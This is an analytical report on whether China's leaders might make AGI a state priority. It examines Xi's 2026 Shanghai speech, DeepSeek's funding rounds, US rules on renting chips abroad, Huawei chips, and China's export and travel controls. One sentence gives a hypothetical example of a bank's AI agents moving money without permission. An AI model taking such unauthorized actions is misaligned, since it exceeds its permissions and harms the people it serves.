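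How much the published plans can show about a state AGI programme depends on the programme's scale. One as large as AI+ would very probably appear in them, because it would need the cooperation of every province and many ministries, and Beijing can't instruct that many officials in secret.

A smaller AGI programme in a few state laboratories or military institutes could go unmentioned in state documents. It would still need many chips and have to recruit from a small group of well-known researchers, so outsiders would probably notice signs of it eventually. But that might take a year or two, which is a long time in AI development.

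The state documents' silence on AGI counts strongly against a large AGI programme, but only slightly against private interest in AGI among China's leaders. Even if Xi thought AGI was likely by 2030, he might leave it to the labs and say little, because a public national campaign could lead Washington to tighten its restrictions on China. The documents would look much the same if he had never given AGI much thought.

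### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the first time he had attended in person. The full text of his speech is valuable because outsiders usually see only summaries of what he tells the Politburo about AI. The official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), never mentions AGI. Xi compares AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He praises AI+, says that the core industries of the smart economy are worth at least 1 trillion yuan, and wants AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity". His offers to developing countries are also practical and include training places and an AI weather-warning system.

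Xi's question about how people should get along with "thinking machines" sounds more ambitious, but it sets no research goal in English or Chinese. It is a rhetorical question, followed by others about ethics and inequality. The official English wording could describe machines that already exist. The Sinocism translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, uses "when machines begin to think", which is closer to the Chinese (当机器开始思考) and emphasises a change that is starting or still to come.

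The speech is a fair test of Johnson's thesis because Xi could have presented general AI as a Chinese ambition and did not. But he was speaking to foreign guests about cooperation, and had just helped to launch an international AI organisation based in Shanghai, so announcing a race to human-level AI would have been out of place. The speech is therefore stronger evidence that AGI is not a public goal than that it is not a private one.

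Xi's remarks on safety may reveal more about what he expects from AI. He said that AI must always remain under human control and called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS told DigiChina that this was his first known reference to loss of control of AI specifically. He had raised the danger in January, but at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. ChinaTalk's believer had argued in 2025 that anyone who fears an AI catastrophe must think very powerful AI is possible. By that reasoning, Xi has moved closer to the labs' view of how powerful AI could become.

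The argument is weaker for loss of control than for human extinction, because people can lose control of AI that isn't AGI, as when a bank's agents start moving money without permission. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders mean the same thing by the term as Western safety researchers do. She points to an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, which seems to extend the idea of human control to preserving human judgment and power.

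Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thinks the labs' progress explains the change. While Chinese models lagged, officials treated model safety as a distant concern and concentrated on regulating applications. Now that the models are close to the frontier, Lu sees Beijing paying more attention to model safety, partly to gain credibility abroad. If Lu is right, companies that pursue AGI have already influenced what Xi says about the risks of AI, although he still describes its benefits in terms of AI+.

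## Chips and money: how far the labs can go without the state

Xi's views on AGI would matter much less if a company could build it without his help. DeepSeek or Moonshot would then need the government only to leave them alone, as it mostly has so far. If they run out of money or chips first, the central leadership would probably be the one to decide whether the country should supply the rest, because the sums are so large.

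Nobody knows what AGI would cost, so it is hard to tell which of these situations the labs are in. In 2024 Yang Zhilin guessed tens of billions of dollars. Liang Wenfeng thinks the search for continual learning needs few chips, but a lab that found the answer with few chips might still need an enormous amount of computing to make full use of it.

### What the labs can spend

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres, according to their published accounts. Alibaba, the nearest Chinese equivalent, planned about $53 billion over three years. DeepSeek raised roughly $23 billion in 2026, including Liang's own money. Moonshot raised over $2 billion in May and hopes for another $3 billion from its listing.

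The comparison is a little unfair to the Chinese labs, because the American cloud companies rent out much of their capacity to customers unconnected with frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like DeepSeek, but they can raise money on far better terms. Both were approaching valuations of a trillion dollars when DeepSeek passed $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. At close to a trillion dollars, either company could raise $23 billion by selling less than 3% of itself. DeepSeek had to issue shares worth over a quarter of the company, some of them to Liang.

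Still, $23 billion is within the range Yang thought AGI would require, and DeepSeek raised nearly all of it from private investors and companies with their own commercial reasons to invest.

### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

In April 2026, The Decoder reported that DeepSeek was said to be raising at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. DeepSeek closed the round two months later at about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion).

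Liang was the largest backer of DeepSeek's funding round, with about 20 billion yuan, as Jiang and Chen found in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*. The national AI fund put in a twentieth of that amount. Early reports had wrongly said that the Big Fund would lead the round.

*DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms, relaying what people with knowledge of the deal told an American outlet. Tencent invested 10 billion yuan and CATL 5 billion. The online retailer JD.com, the games company NetEase and the venture firm IDG Capital invested 3 billion each. They all invested through a limited partnership that Liang manages, instead of buying DeepSeek shares directly. They get no votes and can't sell for five years. In return, they receive financial information and the first chance to invest in later rounds. Liang's team also insisted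 on checking who the real investors in each fund were.

The national AI fund was the only exception. It invested 1 billion yuan directly in DeepSeek, has voting rights and can sell its stake at any time.

The second round was much bigger. In early October, press reports still put it at $12 billion to $15 billion, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. The final amount was reportedly 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed the amount, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that, according to company records from November, a new partnership for the round's investors holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. It also gives a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan, which would make that stake worth about 106 billion yuan. This is consistent with the reported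 amount, although somebody may have calculated the valuation from that amount.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About 50 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan, as reported |
| Valuation afterwards | 338 billion or 400 billion yuan, depending on the source | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang, Tencent, CATL | Tencent and funds backed by CATL, about 10 billion yuan each |
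| Known state-linked investors | National AI fund, 1 billion yuan | China Mobile and a Citic Securities entity, about 8 billion yuan each; China Telecom |
| Investors' votes | None, except for the national AI fund | Not disclosed |
| Lock-up | Five years, except for the national AI fund | Not disclosed |

The October round brought in far more state-linked money than the first. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes some of the investors as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. China Mobile's share of the partnership works out to about 1.3% of DeepSeek, roughly six times the national AI fund's stake.

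These companies do have business reasons to invest. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud services, and MIIT wants telecoms operators to install AI for manufacturers, so a connection with a leading lab is valuable to them.

DeepSeek probably didn't need the money from China Mobile and the Citic entity either. Without them, and with nobody taking their places, the round would still have raised about 89 billion yuan, and Yicai Global describes demand as overwhelming. But some private investors may have been keen partly because they took the state's presence as a sign that DeepSeek was politically safe.

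### What the state's vote can do

The national AI fund paid 1 billion yuan for between 0.25% and 0.3% of DeepSeek, and the October round slightly reduced that stake. Shareholders in a Chinese limited company normally vote in proportion to their capital, and the biggest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles, need two-thirds of the votes. Under those rules, the fund can't pass or block anything by itself, so it can't make DeepSeek build models for steel mills or stop Liang from putting AGI first. It can vote at shareholders' meetings and, like other shareholders, ask to see the minutes and the accounts.

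A small stake can carry extra rights. In 2021 a state-linked investor took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and received one of its three board seats. The reported terms of the DeepSeek deal give the fund no board seat or veto, but such private agreements can contain clauses that are never reported.

The fund's exemption from Liang's terms is better evidence of its position than the size of its vote. Tencent invested ten times as much and got no vote. Liang was selective about his investors and could have filled the round without the fund, yet he gave it terms that he refused everyone else. He may have thought it unwise to offer a state investor less, or the fund's rules may have barred it from putting money into a partnership that a private businessman controls.

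The government can influence DeepSeek without owning shares, because its approval rules, travel limits and controls on technology exports would still apply if the fund sold its stake.

### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Money is now a smaller problem for DeepSeek than chips. Because of American export controls, Chinese labs have rented advanced chips in other countries. A company in Hangzhou or Beijing can use the internet to train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, without the chips entering China. The New York Times reported one such arrangement, in which Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

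Renting one Nvidia B300 chip cost a little over $7 an hour in the autumn of 2026. At that price, the money from DeepSeek's October funding round would be enough to rent more than 200,000 of them for a year. An order that size would push the price up, and DeepSeek has other expenses. But a private Chinese lab could now afford a very large training cluster if American law allowed it.

In November, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this route with a rule that it said would stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule. Since 19 November, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides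 "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The same applies if the computing is for a company whose ultimate parent is Chinese, so a lab can't avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary.

BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is very low by the standards of frontier training. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. The roughly 10,000 older A100 chips that High-Flyer owned before DeepSeek existed would total about four times the limit.

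Splitting the chips between several buildings would not help a lab much, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unit. A lab could in theory rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites, which might be enough to answer users' questions. But training a large model normally requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad if their owner later turns them over to Chinese customers. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, though most American companies are exempt. Some details may change, since the public can comment until 19 January and Morrison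 Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about past arrangements could be challenged.

Moonshot looks especially vulnerable. It rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). People familiar with the company told Reuters that it normally expects six months between major releases, but that losing all overseas computing could stretch this to a year or more. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so in that case its successor might not appear until mid-2027.

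This is Moonshot's estimate for the worst case, and BIS may grant some licences. But Moonshot has little reason to exaggerate, because it is about to sell shares to the public and the estimate could put investors off. Data centre operators also seem to be taking the rule seriously. The Business Times reports that some in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace their Chinese ones.

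The rule may also complicate Moonshot's plan to have American cloud companies host K3. Lawyers would have to decide whether the hosts' chips were computing "for" a Chinese company. Even if the deals went ahead, they would not give Moonshot anywhere to train its next model.

### How much Huawei can replace

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. This would be one of the largest known clusters of Huawei AI chips, and it would use only part of the site, which DeepSeek wants to expand to about a gigawatt of power. Deliveries depend on how fast Huawei can make the chips and may take more than a year, according to 华侨网's *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为昇腾950DT* (2026).

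Huawei designed the 950DT for both training and running models. Each chip should have 144 gigabytes of memory, and Huawei's Atlas 950 system can join up to 8,192 of them so that they work like a single computer. DeepSeek's order would fill about twenty of these systems, though the company has not said how it will connect the chips. Huawei scheduled both products for the last quarter of 2026.

For now, DeepSeek intends to use the Huawei chips only for inference, the running of finished models for users. It still trains mainly on Nvidia chips because training needs the highest possible speed and reliable software, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek，将采购16万颗华为AI芯片* (2026) explains. Faults do less harm in inference, where another chip can take over from one that fails, than in training, where a single fault can hold up thousands of chips.

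The plan should still help DeepSeek's research, because each user it serves on a Huawei chip leaves more Nvidia capacity for experiments. DeepSeek has admitted that a lack of advanced computing limits how many customers it can serve with its largest model. It expected to cut that model's price sharply once Huawei's new systems arrived in quantity, but in August it raised its API prices overall.

Other groups have already trained large models on Chinese chips. In June a team led by Huawei said it had used 1,000 Ascend chips for the later stage of training on a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). That is a fairly modest achievement, since the earlier stage usually takes most of the computing. Meituan did much more, training its own giant model from scratch on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese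 chips, 华侨网 reports. This showed that a private company can train a model from start to finish without Nvidia chips.

By July, Zhipu was using Chinese chips to train its GLM models at a data centre planned for about a gigawatt. But its next flagship, GLM-5.5, is behind schedule, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new American rule on foreign data centres could push the release into 2027. If so, Zhipu probably does not yet have enough Chinese chips for its biggest model.

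Huawei also has trouble making enough good chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) found that only a fraction of its processors and memory stacks meet the intended standard. Huawei sorts them by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors, so that it can sell parts it would otherwise throw away. Shan and Patel nevertheless think the software is already mature, and they expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. DeepSeek's engineers are helping to bring this about, and at the end of September the company released versions of six of its software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. The work is hard and takes up the time of scarce engineers who could otherwise be improving the next model.

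Their forecast may well be right, but DeepSeek would still depend on the government. Beijing doesn't control Nvidia, a foreign company, but it has spent years subsidising the domestic industry that supplies Huawei's chips and could ask that industry to favour particular customers. Officials are also pushing state-linked data centres to buy Chinese chips, which makes them compete with DeepSeek for supply. As long as Huawei can't meet demand, some customers will have to wait, and a ministry that cared about hospitals and factories might prefer DeepSeek to be one of them.

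The labs therefore differ in how far they can go alone. DeepSeek has money for several years, some Nvidia chips and a large order with Huawei. Moonshot has growing sales, but it rents its training hardware from places where American officials can now cut off access. Both can probably keep producing strong models without special help from Beijing. But if AGI needs clusters on the American scale, neither lab has an obvious way to get them privately while the rule is in force and Huawei is short of good chips.

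### How far behind the Chinese models are

Estimates of the capability gap are less reliable than the figures for money and chips. Moonshot has admitted that K3 trailed the best American models, but its own test results are a poor guide to how far. A company chooses which tests to publish, so its results are more likely to understate a gap than to exaggerate it. The results also can't be converted into months, which is how most people measure the gap.

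In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecast that American restrictions could leave Chinese models lagging by up to nine months, but it did not independently measure the present gap.

A lab's lag also depends on when it is measured. Suppose a Chinese lab is four months behind when it releases a model, and American models keep improving at a steady rate. If the lab releases every six months, it will be ten months behind just before its next release and seven months behind on average. If it releases once a year, the lag will reach sixteen months and average ten. Moonshot's longer interval could therefore add about three months to its average lag, even if each new model was as close to the frontier at release as the last.

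Labs can ease this with smaller updates. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If customers find the same, the design would save a great deal of computing.

Part of the dispute is about how Chinese labs got so close. Developers can train a model on a more capable model's answers, a technique called distillation. American officials have accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of American models, and China's Ministry of Commerce denies the accusation.

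OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder, and this seems to be having an effect. One person familiar with Zhipu's plans told Reuters that better safeguards were part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes Chinese developers in general as having long relied on tactics that American companies and officials are now blocking. Zhipu did not immediately comment, and one anonymous source's account of Zhipu is not evidence against Moonshot. K3's training system and efficient use of chips show that Moonshot's engineers can do a lot on their own.

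If the claim about Zhipu is right, the lab has depended on a resource that neither its investors nor the Chinese state can easily replace. Learning from a stronger model can also bring a lab close to the frontier for much less money than taking the lead would require, because a leading lab has no stronger model to learn from. Beijing could give Zhipu money, electricity and earlier access to Huawei's chips, but it cannot make Anthropic or OpenAI let Zhipu query their models.

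## How a lab's ambition could become a state priority

Beijing can offer a lab more electricity and Chinese-made chips than private investors can, but its leaders would first have to decide that AGI was worth those resources. No law sets out how a company's goal becomes a national one. Past cases suggest roughly five steps, which can overlap or come in a different order, and an idea can fail at any of them.

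1. A result gets the leaders' attention. It has to be easy to grasp, and officials have to think it is about general AI. They may just see a good product that more factories should use. A breakthrough in continual learning, which Liang Wenfeng wants most, might mean nothing to a Politburo member until somebody built a product with it.
2. A senior leader meets the founder. Leaders often hold such meetings to reassure business or to collect opinions on a draft, so the founder may get no chance to argue for AGI.
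3. Advisers and ministries write a proposal. They may never agree on one, because many of the people who understand frontier AI work for labs or institutes that would gain or lose from the decision.
4. Local trials move up. Beijing often lets a city or province try a policy and then extends it. This suits hospital software, which a city can test within a year. It suits AGI badly, because a small trial of a giant training cluster would prove very little.
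5. The central government assigns money and an official who answers for the result. The effort can still come apart here if a ministry divides the budget among dozens of applicants.

### AlphaGo and ChatGPT

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. That May, the NDRC and three other agencies published a three-year AI plan. Advisers at the Chinese Academy of Engineering were already arguing for a bigger national effort when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in May 2017. The State Council issued its AI plan two months later. AlphaGo probably helped the advisers win their argument, though calling the State Council's plan China's answer to AlphaGo, as people often do, slightly overstates the program's influence.

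AlphaGo may have helped to put AI on the Chinese leadership's agenda, and AI then became the subject of a national programme. The science ministry coordinated the work, provinces wrote their own plans, and investors followed. Chinese companies' share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment, although the national plan came too late in 2017 to explain all of that rise. But AlphaGo did not make general intelligence the goal. Chinese leaders then thought of AI mainly as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and automated factories, so the country mostly built those.

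ChatGPT was a worse surprise, because many in the Party had believed that China had largely caught up. It also came when the economy was weak, with growth of about 3% in 2022 and youth unemployment above 20% by June 2023. The Politburo mentioned general AI five months after ChatGPT's release, but Beijing mostly just gave the labs permission to go ahead. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have required developers to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which is practically impossible. Scholars published objections, and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly. The final rules, issued in July, were considerably softer, as Carnegie recounts.

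Some cities also set up general AI programmes, but the central government did not turn them into a large national one. Both surprises came from abroad, so the leaders had no Chinese founder to meet.

### DeepSeek R1 and Liang's two meetings

DeepSeek's R1 is the closest precedent for a future AGI programme, because its maker was Chinese and already said it was aiming for AGI.

Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025 to discuss the draft of the government's annual work report. DeepSeek released R1 on the same day, so Li's office must have invited him because of earlier work. Liang also attended Xi Jinping's larger meeting with private business leaders on 17 February, but he was not one of the six executives who spoke. ChinaTalk noted in its 2025 debate that the most prestigious seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei, BYD and Xiaomi.

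The work report in March backed AI+, which was already in the previous year's report, as well as AI phones and computers and the wide use of large models. ChinaTalk's sceptic concludes that if Liang had hoped to persuade Li to push for AGI, he failed. But nobody outside the meeting knows whether he asked. He was turning investors away at the time, so he may not have wanted state backing either.

Founders have reason to be wary of the leadership's favour. In 2013 Li Keqiang, then premier, invited Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, to exclusive meetings and praised the company for creating jobs. In 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ma's finance company, Ant Group, and then fined Alibaba $2.8 billion.

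In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years for AI, and Zhipu's chief executive helped to launch the scheme. ChinaTalk's believer takes this as proof of commitment, but the money was for the whole industry, including chips, robots, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis. State banks are also risk-averse, and research into continual learning may produce nothing.

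### Why the shock led to more deployment

Part of the reason is that AI+ already existed. A surprise gives officials a reason to act quickly, and speeding up an existing policy is faster than designing a new one. Before the State Council issued detailed opinions in August 2025, AI+ was, in the Carnegie Endowment's description, more like a "policy meme" than a plan with duties for each ministry, so almost anything could count as carrying it out. Doctors used DeepSeek's models to help plan treatment, hotel groups used them for customer service, and officials used them to look for missing people.

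R1 was also free to download, so any province could adapt it, even though none could sensibly train its own frontier model. State-owned companies and local governments rushed to adapt it, often despite heavy debts, because doing so showed their superiors that they were keeping up. They had done much the same after the 2017 plan.

R1's success itself probably mattered most. It suggested that a private Chinese company could get close to the frontier cheaply and without a state programme. An official who wanted China to have frontier models could reasonably conclude that it was getting them anyway and that it lacked users. Carnegie finds that, since 2017, Chinese leaders have loosened technology rules and pursued growth when they thought China was behind, and tightened control when they felt strong. If that pattern holds, leaders who felt strong after R1 would be unlikely to start a crash programme.

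The leaders may not have believed in AGI, which would also explain what they did. But the other reasons would have led to much the same policy even if several leaders did believe in it, so the DeepSeek episode is weaker evidence about their beliefs than it first appears.

Officials and state media treated the successes of 2026 in a similar way. In September the science minister, Yin Hejun, listed open-source models among China's achievements, alongside quantum computers and Moon and Mars probes, Xinhua reported. That month the state broadcaster CCTV praised Kimi K3 in a feature about bringing large models into industry. The feature's examples included an "AI furnace master" that adjusts the steelmaking process at Baosteel. Liu Chong, of a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, told CCTV that the next stage of AI would ultimately be about helping industries.

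If this explanation is right, a Chinese breakthrough is unlikely to trigger a state AGI programme. An American breakthrough that Chinese labs could not match would be more likely to trigger one, and something like such a breakthrough happened in April 2026.

### Mythos

That month Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Selected organisations could use it through Project Glasswing to repair their own systems first.

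Cybersecurity firms close to the state called on Chinese labs to build a "Mythos-class" model, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tighter chip controls. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June Tang Jie of Zhipu told Elon Musk on X that China would have such a model before the end of the year.

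Officials talked more about prevention. In June Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at the NDRC, relayed a message from Xi that China would control risks, strengthen prevention and explore cooperation on regulating AI. Meanwhile, the Commerce Ministry was meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to China's best models. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the talks covered unreleased models.

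Regulators had no standard way to stop a model before its release or to decide who could use it, according to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). Their existing checks mainly covered political content. The government did not seem to interfere when Moonshot released K3 in July. One ChinaTalk writer concluded that the government did not appear to monitor new models for dangerous cyber or biological abilities.

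Beijing faces a hard choice over whether to restrict foreign access to new Chinese models. If a Chinese lab gave away a model as capable as Mythos, hackers could use it against Chinese companies and ministries, or against other countries, which would blame China. But as Trivium China points out, cutting foreigners off from new models could ruin the labs' position abroad, where Moonshot now earns most of its money.

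Four ChinaTalk writers guessed how Beijing would treat the first Chinese model of this kind. Two thought the most likely outcome was staged access, starting with ministries and trusted companies, and gave it probabilities of 65% and 45%. A third gave 45% each to staged access and an ordinary open release. The fourth, Irene Zhang, gave 45% to secrecy, with only the lab and the government using the full model.

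Mythos is relevant to AGI because it is a general model, not a specialised hacking tool. A security ministry that wanted its equal would need a lab that trains very strong general models. It would then have a reason to support that lab unrelated to applications such as AI phones or the use of AI in cement kilns. This is the most plausible way for the labs' ambition to attract state money. Such a programme might still stop well short of AGI, since the ministry could lose interest once the model was good enough at hacking. By early December the only known official response was restrictions, and the companies were building their own versions of Mythos.

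### Controls on people, capital and models

The state first imposed controls on people. After DeepSeek released R1, officials in Zhejiang, its home province, reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters not to approach its staff. The Carnegie Endowment reports that some employees handed in their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. The authorities also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

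In 2026 the authorities limited foreign travel by top specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September they were telling some executives in AI and chips that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. State Council rules that took effect the same month allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security", including those who break the rules on exporting technology. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said outsiders would learn how far these powers reach only from actual cases (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

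The best-known case involving capital is Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents. Meta bought it for $2 billion, but the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase. According to FDD, the government also investigated whether Manus had broken export-control law when it tried to leave China. By October, Manus was raising money on its own again.

Beijing has since moved to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology, and in July officials and companies discussed who should be allowed to fund AI start-ups. Such limits matter a good deal to start-ups like Moonshot and Shanghai-based StepFun, which have to raise money repeatedly, and less to Alibaba, which can pay for its own research. If foreign investors stay away, state-backed funds and telecoms companies will probably provide a larger share of the start-ups' money, even if nobody in government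 planned it.

The main step on models came on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. The proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with it. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the controls would also cover large models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, have over 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the ten most capable in the world. Stan's source for these figures is a social-media account linked to CCTV.

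Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter limit. The controls would not apply to it, because its weights are already public, but they would probably apply to its successor. Moonshot could still sell access to the successor over the internet, because the Commerce Ministry does not count that as exporting technology. If Moonshot wanted to publish the successor's weights, it would get a licence more or less automatically. The ministry promises the same treatment to Chinese companies that build their own computing centres abroad.

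Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they export anything on it. DeepSeek and another lab, MiniMax, completed registration within a week. Registration partly fills the gap that Trivium China described in July, because officials can now learn about some releases in advance. If they later want to block a release, they could stop granting every licence automatically.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
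|---|---|
| Exit bans to protect technological security | In force since 15 September |
| Travel permission for some AI executives and their families | In use, according to Bloomberg's sources |
| Reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus | Ordered, and the companies have split |
| Registration before exporting listed AI technology | In force since 16 October, as a temporary measure |
| Export list with 23 AI technologies | Draft; comments closed on 15 November, with no final list reported |
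| Barring some models from any public release | Under discussion in July; no known decision |
| Tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models | Under discussion in July; no known decision |

### Whether the controls are evidence of an AGI goal

A government that wanted AGI would try to keep its researchers at home and its best models out of foreign hands, but so would a government that merely saw its AI as valuable and dangerous. Such controls are therefore useful evidence that a state wants AGI only where these two governments would act differently.

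The October proposal covers 40 technologies, and 17 of them are unrelated to AI, including gene therapy platforms and methods for making solar cells. Beijing restricts the export of polysilicon technology because China leads in solar manufacturing and wants to stay ahead. The same motive could explain much of the AI list, even if Beijing doesn't expect AI to transform civilisation.

Similarly, the government stopped Manus's sale to Meta even though Manus was not a frontier lab. Manus had built its agent on other companies' models, so China would have lost only a good product and some talented engineers by letting Meta keep the company.

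The easy licences for open models are harder to reconcile with an AGI goal. If Xi believed that whoever first built AGI would dominate the world, he would hardly let Moonshot publish its best work for American companies to download. In the same month as the export proposal, the Party and State Council again stressed AI+. Regulators have not been especially lenient with the labs either. In September the Cyberspace Administration was reportedly examining DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.

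Some evidence points the other way. Officials have set thresholds for computing, size and capability that separate frontier general models from the rest of AI, which they did not need to do when they cared mainly about censorship. The travel limits also retain the small group of people an AGI programme would need.

But the controls may also drive talent away. Bloomberg pointed out that researchers with global ambitions may leave China early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to stop. A government in a hurry to reach AGI might accept that risk, or it might think the loss of talent too dangerous. On balance, the controls show that Beijing regards frontier AI as a strategic asset, but they are only weak evidence that it wants AGI.

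### Forces for and against a national programme

China has a tradition of concentrating state, university and company resources on one technological goal, which officials call the whole-nation system (举国体制). The usual model is "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and its first satellite. ChinaTalk notes that the programme was so secret that some of its researchers could not talk about their work until decades later. In April 2025, Xi called for using a "new" version of the system for AI, but he also asked for a focus on applications.

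This system works best when the goal is clear. When Chinese scientists built an atomic bomb, they knew it was possible and roughly how it worked, because other countries had already tested their own. Nobody has shown how to build AGI, so officials would have to choose among Liang's plan for continual learning, brain-inspired computing, embodied systems and several other ideas, and they could easily pick the wrong one. Matching Mythos would be more like building the bomb, because a working example exists.

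American restrictions strengthen China's case for self-reliance. The day after Washington announced its November rule on renting chips abroad, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The rule may also make the labs more dependent on the state. As long as Moonshot could rent Nvidia chips in other countries, it had little reason to ask a ministry for help. If it loses that access, officials who control the supply of Chinese chips will have more influence over what it builds.

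The shortage of chips is a reason to pool them, but it is also the main obstacle to doing so. ChinaTalk's sceptic said in 2025 that China had added over a million AI chips the year before, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but that they were spread across small and often underused data centres. The central government could order the owners to share them. But much of that hardware would be poorly suited to frontier training, and officials would have to take the good chips from other users, such as Alibaba's cloud customers, another lab, or the hospitals and factories that AI+ is meant to help.

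Beijing would also have to choose a lab, or force several to work together. Each lab has powerful backers who would object if a rival got the chips. The lead also changes quickly. If an official had picked Zhipu as the national champion in June 2026, the choice would have looked wrong in July, when K3 came out. Provincial leaders would also resist, because their superiors judge them on jobs and taxes, which come mostly from ordinary industry.

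One of the ChinaTalk writers thinks Xi learned from the crackdown on technology companies that the state can't be relied on to produce breakthroughs of this kind. That is a guess about Xi's thinking, but the labs' record does support leaving them alone, because they reached their present position with fairly little central direction.

According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Chinese officials want AI that they can monitor and steer throughout the economy. A system that could do most human work and improve itself would be much harder to steer than a model that inspects steel. Fear of losing control of such a system might lead China's leaders to slow the labs down, or to take over the most advanced work so that no private company controlled it. From outside, a takeover could look just like enthusiasm for AGI.

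For now, the obstacles to AGI becoming a state priority look stronger than the pressures towards it. If the leadership starts a concentrated programme, it will more likely target chips or cyber capability than AGI by name, because ministries already want those things and can tell when they have them.

### Signs of a change

A sign should change one's estimate of the chance that Beijing has an AGI programme according to how much more likely the sign is with such a programme than without one. Someone who starts at 10% should move to about 53% after seeing a sign that is ten times as likely with a programme as without one, but only to about 14% if the sign is one and a half times as likely.

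This ranking starts with the signs that should matter most.

| Sign | Effect on the estimate | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The state takes advanced chips from other users and gives them to one lab for training | Very large | A military or cyber model |
| A named AGI megaproject with a large budget and a senior official in charge | Very large; small without the money | Officials use "general AI" to mean large models |
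| The state forces leading labs to merge | Moderate to large | Ending a price war or rescuing a weak company |
| Several leading researchers stop publishing and disappear from public view | Moderate | Stricter secrecy or better-paid private work |
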